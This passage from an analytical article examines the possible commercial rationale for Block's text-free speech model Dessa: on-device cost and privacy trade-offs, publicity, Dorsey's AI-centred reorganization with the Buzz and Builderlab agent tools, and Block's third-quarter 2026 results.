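The commercial case for Dessa is stronger if it runs on a machine in the shop. Block has published no costs or plans for such a product, so this is an inference from other companies' prices and an assumed price of $3,500 for a suitable laptop.

A hosted voice service charges for every hour of conversation, while a laptop costs the same however much it is used. Over three years, the laptop becomes cheaper than a $3 service once it handles

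3,500 ÷ (3 × 365 × 3) ≈ 1.07 hours

of conversation a day, or about 21 telephone orders of three minutes each. A busy pizzeria would easily pass that, but a hairdresser who takes six bookings a day would not.

The laptop compares much less favorably with a speech pipeline. Transcription and synthesis cost about 60 cents an hour at xAI's prices, excluding the text language model, so the laptop would have to be used for more than five hours of conversation a day to pay for itself. The price of the hardware matters just as much. If Block could shrink Dessa to run on a $700 device, 13 minutes of conversation a day would be enough to make it cheaper than the $3 service.

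Part of this saving would only move the cost from Block to its customers. Block would no longer pay for computing power every time someone ordered a pizza, so it could charge a flat monthly fee without worrying about heavy users. But the shop would have to buy the machine, which would sit idle most of the day and might still be unable to take two calls at once during the dinner rush. A shared server can answer one shop's calls while another shop has none, so Block might be able to charge well under $3 an hour if it hosted Dessa itself, which would shrink the advantage of a local machine.

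The privacy benefit is clearer. People ordering by voice give their names, phone numbers and addresses, and a microphone on a counter also picks up whoever is standing nearby. A hosted service sends all this audio to Block or its supplier. With a local model, the audio could stay in the shop and only the finished order would need to leave, so there would be no central collection of customers' voices for anyone to steal or demand.

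Whether running the model locally would keep customers' recordings private depends on how Block designed the product, because local software can still upload recordings. Shops might also want to keep recordings to settle disputes about what a customer asked for, and a laptop behind a counter is probably easier to break into than a data center. Customers also wouldn't be anonymous to Block, which would still process the payment and know when and where they bought something.

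A local model could also keep working when the internet connection failed, and network delays wouldn't disrupt its timing. Both would be useful in a shop. But none of these advantages depends on leaving text out of the training, since Moshi, which was trained on a great deal of text, also ran on a MacBook.

### Publicity for the Block name

Many people still know Block as Square, and Caffier offers the less flattering explanation that the company "perhaps" saw a chance to make its newer name familiar through free press coverage.

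The launch resembled a publicity campaign, though this is a guess about Block's motive. It came with a superlative from Dorsey, easily shared recordings and a page full of jokes. The privacy notice shows that Block also set up a separate website, dessa.com. Almost nobody could use the model, so attention was the main thing Block could gain from announcing it, and the launch post received a lot of attention.

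Thurairatnam's team had also learned from the fake Rogan recording that a striking demonstration can attract attention without a release. The recording made their small startup widely known even though nobody else could use the program. Square bought the company nine months later, but there is no evidence that the recording led to the sale. Attention could also help a small lab recruit researchers who would otherwise go to OpenAI or Google.

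Publicity is a good explanation for why Block announced Dessa before it had a paper, a product or a test result to show, but a poor one for eight years of research, because a company can get attention much faster and more cheaply. "Dessa" was also an odd name for the model if the aim was to promote Block's own name, and the results were mixed. Laidlaw and the Chinese site 爱范儿 both credited Twitter's founder in their headlines and left Block out.

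### Dorsey's turn to AI

Dessa also appeared in a year when Dorsey was rebuilding the whole company around AI. Block cut more than 40% of its jobs in 2026, and 商傳媒 puts the cost of the reorganization at about $495 million. In August, Dorsey said AI was helping Block develop and release products faster despite the cuts, and that other businesses could do the same (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*).

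Block then began offering its own AI tools to those businesses. On 21 July it released Buzz. PYMNTS's *Dorsey's Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026) describes it as an open-source workspace that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) join alongside employees. Buzz logs each agent's actions under its own identity.

Builderlab, the business platform that Block launched in November, extends this idea. Block gives the software away and charges for the convenience of a hosted version (Faye, 2026, *Block Builderlab Launch Event 2026*). Dorsey said at the launch that Block built the tools because it needed them and opened them up because the opportunity was far bigger than Block.

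Dessa seems poorly suited to be the voice of Buzz's agents. Faye reports that the agents have names, avatars and personalities, so a voice would be a natural addition. But they have to do office work and leave a record of it, and Dessa can't read a document or type a command. By Block's account, Dessa also picks its own personality, and a business might not want an agent whose personality could change from one day to the next.

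Dessa doesn't fit the way Builderlab makes money either. If customers ran the model on their own laptops, Block would have nothing to host. It could charge a license fee or sell the hardware instead, but that would be a different business. According to 商傳媒, Dorsey also argues that open source is the best way to attract outside developers, prove a technology's value and spread it quickly, but so far Block hasn't released Dessa as open source.

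The reorganization can't explain why the speech research began, because the research started years earlier. But Block kept paying people to work on a model with no announced use while it eliminated more than 40% of its jobs, which suggests that Dorsey wanted it. Whether the lab was larger before the cuts is not public.

Dorsey's Block had also gone well beyond payments before 2026, so a speech lab is less surprising there than at most payments firms. The company owns the music service Tidal and a business called Proto that makes Bitcoin-mining equipment. 品傳媒's *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026) reports that Block's Bitcoin operations earned $52 million in gross profit in the third quarter, half as much as a year earlier, mainly because Block chose to lower some of Cash App's Bitcoin fees.

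### The third-quarter results

Block published its third-quarter results on 3 November, eleven days after it announced Dessa. This was a natural occasion to tell investors about the model if the company regarded it as an important future product.

The news coverage doesn't make clear whether Dessa came up in the shareholder letter or on the earnings call, but it gives no sign that Block presented the model as a source of income. Dorsey's letter credited Neighborhoods, another Block project, with helping Cash App reach 60 million monthly active accounts. Shaju and Srivastava (2026) don't mention Dessa in the Reuters report *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, but they report that Owen Jennings, the chief operating officer, expected Block to earn its first revenue directly from AI tools in the fourth quarter.

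By that account, Block had earned no direct revenue from AI tools by the end of September. Jennings presumably meant Builderlab, because Block was about to start selling it, while Dessa had no price or customers.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Millions of dollars | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Cash App gross profit | 2,070 | +27% |
| Square gross profit | 1,160 | +14% |
| Total gross profit | 3,240 | +22% |
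| Product development spending | 636 | −11% |
| Losses on loans and other money owed | 602 | +66% |

Product development spending fell from about 27% of gross profit to 20% in a year. 商傳媒 reads the lower spending and higher profit as a sign that AI and automation are making up for the missing staff, but the figures don't establish that. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the jump in operating profit almost entirely to Cash App's lending, which grew by 40% to $19 billion. Lending can grow quickly whether or not AI has replaced anyone, and its growth contributed to the rising losses in the table.

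Block doesn't report what the Dessa lab costs, but it is probably very little by comparison. If the lead, six researchers and three interns cost $1 million each a year, which is high for the interns, and the rack of processors cost $4 million, the total for a year would be $14 million. Block spends that much on product development in about two days. Failed experiments, extra computing power and buying recordings could raise the total a great deal, but even at ten times this estimate, the lab would account for less than 6% of a year's product development spending.

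The best-supported explanation for Dessa is that people who had worked on artificial speech for years wanted to know whether a model could learn it without text, and their chief executive was enthusiastic about AI and could easily afford to let them find out. The project cost Block little enough to make sense without a secret product plan. Dorsey may also hope to put Dessa into Square's ordering machines one day. A price list, a trial with restaurants or job advertisements for engineers to connect Dessa to Square would be good evidence of that, but none was publicly known by early December.
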